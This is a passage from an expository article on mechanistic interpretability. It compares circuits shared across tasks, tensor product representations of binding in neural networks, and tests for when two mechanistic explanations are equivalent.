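In both tasks, the model has to copy one of several options. Both circuits start with heads that detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and end with mover heads. In between, the circuit for names relies on inhibition heads, while the one for colours relies on heads that gather information about the object in the question and direct the movers towards its colour. When the researchers stopped the gathering heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what random guessing among the three colours would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left accuracy unchanged.

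The most important heads for the two tasks numbered 32 in total, and 25 of them belonged to both circuits.

The circuit for names also suggested why the model got half the colours wrong. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of concentrating it on the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit worked as it does for names, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. Later heads also changed as expected from the circuit for names. This is better evidence than the count of shared heads, because the researchers used findings from one task to predict a repair on another. However, it shows only what these heads can do under suitable conditions, not how the model answers without the adjustment.

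The amount of overlap depends on how one measures it. The circuit for names has 29 heads and the one for colours has 28, so the 25 shared heads are 86% of one, 89% of the other and 78% of the two combined. A different threshold for "most important" would change all three figures, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact measure. Two random sets of these sizes would share only about 2 of the model's 384 heads, so chance can't explain the overlap. But the 25 heads might be heads the model uses for nearly everything. Some evidence against this comes from GPT-2 small, where Merullo and colleagues report that the circuit for predicting that a war ended in a later year than it began has essentially no overlap with the circuit for names.

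### Shared parts can do different work

Results from larger models make such counts look less informative. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models with 2 to 4 billion weights on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and school science questions. They used an automated method to score every attention head and feed-forward block for its effect on the answer to each input. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the task's inputs.

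The circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, calculated like the 25 out of 32 above. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing the same number of randomly chosen parts of the same types. So the parts matter, but about equally for every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, most of the parts shared by all the tasks were feed-forward blocks, and the few attention heads among them had general-purpose roles.

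Li and Subramani found the opposite pattern with individual neurons. Removing the neurons in a task's circuit hurt that task far more than removing those in another task's circuit. But each circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical input. Whether a model seems to reuse its parts therefore depends heavily on the size of the parts examined.

Circuits differed more between methods than between tasks. When Li and Subramani applied a second scoring method, its circuit for a task had an overlap of only 0.23 with the first method's circuit for the same task. Some of the agreement between tasks may therefore come from the method's tendency to select certain parts of the model, such as feed-forward blocks.

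Comparing the outputs of shared attention heads is more informative than counting the heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two ways of prompting a model for the same task shared 73% of what it calls lexical task heads, and that these shared heads produced the same output for both prompts. Unrelated tasks often used different heads, and a head used in two tasks often produced a different output for each.

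In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) held the facts constant and changed only the task. Each prompt stated which of the links A→B, B→C and A→C existed. The instruction was to determine either whether there was a path from A to C through B or whether there was a direct link from A to C. They pushed the output of an early attention head up and down and measured how later heads responded. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the instruction more than doubled the early head's influence on one later head, from 0.011 to 0.024. Its influence on another went from −0.015 to almost zero.

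Researchers switched the task in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B by adding a vector to the activations in an early layer, without changing the written instruction. The same heads then responded to a different fact. Finding the same heads in several tasks is therefore not enough to establish a shared mechanism. Researchers also have to show that the heads respond to corresponding information and affect later parts of the model in corresponding ways.

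### Multiplying each item by its position

Zhang and McCoy look for common structure in the form of the activations instead of in lists of components. A network that reverses 2, 1, 7 must represent which digit is in which position, which is called the binding problem. Adding together one vector per digit would lose the order. Giving each pair of token and position its own vector would preserve it, but 20 possible tokens and six positions would require 120 unrelated vectors.

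Their candidate, Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation, needs only 26 vectors in this case, one for each token and one for each position. The tokens are "fillers" and the positions are "roles". The network multiplies each filler by its role and adds up the products:

f₂ ⊗ r₁ + f₁ ⊗ r₂ + f₇ ⊗ r₃

Here f₂ is the vector for the digit 2, r₁ is the vector for the first position, and ⊗ multiplies every coordinate of one by every coordinate of the other, which gives a grid of numbers. With invented vectors, the calculation looks like this:

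| Pair | Filler | Role | Top row of grid | Bottom row of grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in first position | (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 in second position | (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 7 in third position | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Sum | | | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

The sequence 2, 7, 1 gives a different grid, with rows (1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0).

To read back the digit at a given position, one takes the dot product of each row with a vector u, chosen so that its dot product with that position's role is 1 and with every other role is 0. For the second position, u = (0, 1, 0). The top row gives 1 and the bottom row gives 0, which form (1, 0), the filler for the digit 1. For the first position, u = (1, −1, 0), which gives (0, 1), the filler for 2. Such a u exists for every position as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

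A network's activations probably don't form such a tidy grid, so Zhang and McCoy allow one more matrix and a constant vector, which stretch, rotate and shift the grid into an activation of the right size.

### Four methods from one formula

To test the formula, they trained its vectors and its matrix to reproduce a network's activations, while the network itself stayed fixed.

| Networks | Input | Share of variance explained (R²) |
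|---|---|---|
| Six small recurrent networks | Sequences of six tokens to copy or reverse | 0.94 on average |
| Three embedding models | Sentences with a subject, verb and object | over 0.90 |
| Three language models, up to 20 billion weights | The same sentences, at the full stop | over 0.60 |

Embedding models may fit better than the language models because they are trained to turn a text into a single vector, for example for search. For the small networks, the researchers also replaced the real activation with the formula's vector as input to the output stage. The network still produced the whole correct sequence 99.97% of the time.

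If activations have this form, four familiar findings follow from it:

- **Analogies.** Changing the second digit from 1 to 5 always adds the same vector, whatever the other digits are. So the activation for 2, 1, 7 minus the one for 3, 1, 0 plus the one for 3, 5, 0 equals the one for 2, 5, 7.
- **Linear probes.** Undoing the final matrix and multiplying by u are both linear steps, so a single matrix can perform them together.
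- **Sparse autoencoders.** Each pair, such as "actor" as subject, adds one fixed vector, which an autoencoder can learn as one of its elements.
- **Patching.** Replacing an activation from a sentence about an actor with one from a sentence about a linguist changes only the filler for the subject.

Zhang and McCoy then built each tool from the fitted formula. Their probes largely matched trained ones and did badly at the same positions. In three language models, patches calculated from the formula had almost the same effects as real ones, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and tokens.

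This is an impressive amount to get from one equation, but the four findings aren't independent confirmations, because the other tools' success largely follows once the formula fits the activations closely. The findings also don't favour multiplication over the simpler alternative, in which every pair of token and position has its own unrelated vector. The analogy above would still work under that alternative, because the shared vectors would cancel in the same way, and a probe, an autoencoder and a patch could succeed too. To support multiplication, the formula has to predict the vector for a pair it wasn't trained on. Zhang and McCoy report from an exploratory test that it can.

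The result also covers only sentences with the template "the … will … the …", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The subject is always the second word, so the fit doesn't show whether the model encodes the grammatical role or just the position. Zhang and McCoy leave inputs with varying structure, including syntax trees, to future work.

### Longer sentences, code and logic

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), a broader companion work, fits the same kind of formula to the activations at full stops in seven language models, including for sentences with subordinate clauses and passives. For these varied sentences, roles that count a word's position from both ends of the sentence fitted much better than roles taken from a syntax tree. The activation at the full stop therefore seems to encode mainly word order. The study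 measured the quality of these fits with a separately trained decoder, so they are evidence about how the representations are formed, not about how the models use them.

To test whether a model uses the structure, McCoy and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. At every layer, they replaced its activations for the varying part of the prompt with vectors from the formula. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. They could also edit one pair at a time. For instance, when they subtracted the term for "polite" as a description of the object and added the term for "polite" as a description of the subject, the model behaved as if "polite" had described the subject in the prompt. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

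The most direct evidence for multiplication comes from withholding pairs. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without any list that had C in third place, then tested it on such lists. If the network gave every pair its own unrelated vector, the missing pair's vector could not be inferred from the other lists. A decoder could then only assign the leftover letters to the leftover places at random. With three missing pairs, it would have a one in six (1/3!) chance of being right. The formula did much better than this for almost every network, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS-20b or for one of the small transformers.

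Many other proposals for binding are special cases of this formula, so a good fit can't distinguish between them. A good fit also doesn't show that the network contains everything in the formula, since roles defined by position from both ends can reproduce roles defined by position from one end.

Only the form of the equation stayed the same across tasks. McCoy and colleagues chose the roles to suit each task and trained new vectors for each network and layer. This is weaker consistency than a direction that carries over unchanged, because they could fit the formula to each case.

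### When the method explains the agreement

The main objection to arguing from consistency is that linear tools may find linear structure everywhere. If they do, ten successes with the same tool could be due more to the tool than to the networks.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.2, so the odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. An experiment succeeds with a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. After three independent successes, the odds are

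0.25 × (0.8 / 0.2)³ = 16

which is a probability of about 0.94. Now suppose the method is so flexible that it succeeds with a probability of 0.7 even if the hypothesis is false. The odds become

0.25 × (0.8 / 0.7)³ ≈ 0.37

and the probability is only about 0.27. Three successes have hardly moved it.

Researchers rarely know which case they are in, and even a slight suspicion that the method succeeds on anything weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it does, and a 90% chance that it works as in the first case. Three successes then give the explanation a probability of 0.57. Ten successes in a row give only 0.33, because a sound method would probably have failed at least once by then. Testing the method on a control where it should fail can help more than several further successes. If it does fail there, it can't be a method that succeeds on anything, and the probability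 after three successes returns to 0.94.

The simplest way to reduce the artefact is to fit a direction, map or formula on one task, then freeze its parameters and apply it to the next, so that it can't be adjusted to fit the new task. Testing on the withheld pairs does the same within one task. Freezing doesn't exclude every artefact, since a direction may track the same wrong property on both tasks.

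A second kind of control tests the method on networks that lack the structure. Flexible maps failed this test when they found a variable for indirect objects in untrained models. McCoy and colleagues passed a version of it. They built some networks by hand that combined items with positions systematically and others that did not, and their formula predicted new pairs only for the first group. It would be informative to compare the language-model fits of 0.60 with fits to an untrained transformer. Its attention heads already add up contributions from earlier words, so a sum of one vector per word might explain a fair amount of the variance before any training.

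The researcher can also predict where a structure should be absent. McCoy and colleagues trained small networks to copy, reverse or interleave letters. These tasks depend on order, so a formula that ignores order should fit the networks badly, and it did in every case. The same formula fitted well when they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. Extra flexibility didn't explain the good fits either, since 729 roles based on a letter's neighbours did worse than 21 roles based on its position counted from both ends.

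### When are two explanations the same?

Before claiming that two models share a structure, researchers need a way to tell whether their explanations of the two are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, called Congruity, doesn't require anyone to write the interpretations down:

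1. For each of two networks, make variants by changing components that play no part in the task. The variants should still work in the same way as the original.
2. Compare the activations of each network with those of its own variant and those of the other network. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear map can turn one into the other.
3. Count how often a network is more similar to its own variant.

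If both networks work the same way, a network's own variant should be closer about half the time, and the score is 1. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0. If it is closer 90% of the time, the score is 0.2.

Sun and Toneva checked the test on 600 transformers built to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six known algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Scores between different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and scores between sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01, so the test also detects partial similarity.

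They then applied it to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had also found that the two families use different circuits. A good explanation of how GPT-2 chooses "Mary" may therefore be false of Pythia, even though both give the same answer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) similarly reports that models with about a billion weights relied on different types of attention pattern for this task.

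The answer also depends on the level of description. All successful models are equivalent if the interpretation is just "outputs the name that occurs once", but no two models are equivalent if it includes every weight. Sun and Toneva prove that researchers must choose some level. Their test also requires knowing the circuit well enough to change only what lies outside it. It compares activations linearly, so it might wrongly count two networks as different if they stored the same variable on differently curved surfaces.

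### When separate structures explain more

A shared explanation is better only if it predicts new results about as well as separate ones do. Mohapatra and Bassett compared the two approaches directly. For each prompt, they estimated how a later head responds to an earlier one, before and after switching the model's task. They then predicted the later head's response to a new intervention, using either the estimate for the current task or the average of the two. Compared with the average, the current task's estimate reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma 2 9B, so treating the two tasks alike would make predictions much less accurate there, but by only 5.0% in Qwen3 14B. The comparison may overstate the case for separate mechanisms, because an average of two estimates isn't necessarily the best shared one.

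The formula for being hard to vary also penalizes separate explanations for the extra bits needed to describe them. If a second mechanism takes 20 bits to describe, it is worth adding if it raises the log probability of the results by 50 bits, but the shared explanation is better if the increase is only 5 bits. There is no agreed way to count the bits for a real circuit, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the right measure of simplicity an open question.

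Tasks often share structure at one level and differ at another. The small networks that copy lists and the ones that reverse them both fit the multiplicative formula, but copying networks generally fit better with positions counted from the start, and reversing networks with positions counted from the end. GPT-OSS-20b shows a similar contrast. Its activations at full stops fitted word order better than syntax, but when the model had to turn sentences into the passive or change their tense, edits based on grammatical structure worked, while edits based on word order mostly failed. A single form of binding with roles that vary by task describes these results better than either one fixed set of roles or a new kind of encoding for every task.

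A structure's failure to transfer to a second task is the hardest result to interpret. It is evidence that the model uses separate structures if the tasks themselves require different ones, as with counting from the start or from the end. It is weaker evidence if the second task is longer, or if the model often gets it wrong, as may have happened with the truth probes on counting. Researchers can tell these cases apart by fitting a new structure on the second task alone. If the new structure works well there and the old one doesn't, the model encodes the information differently. If neither works, the model may not have worked out the answer.
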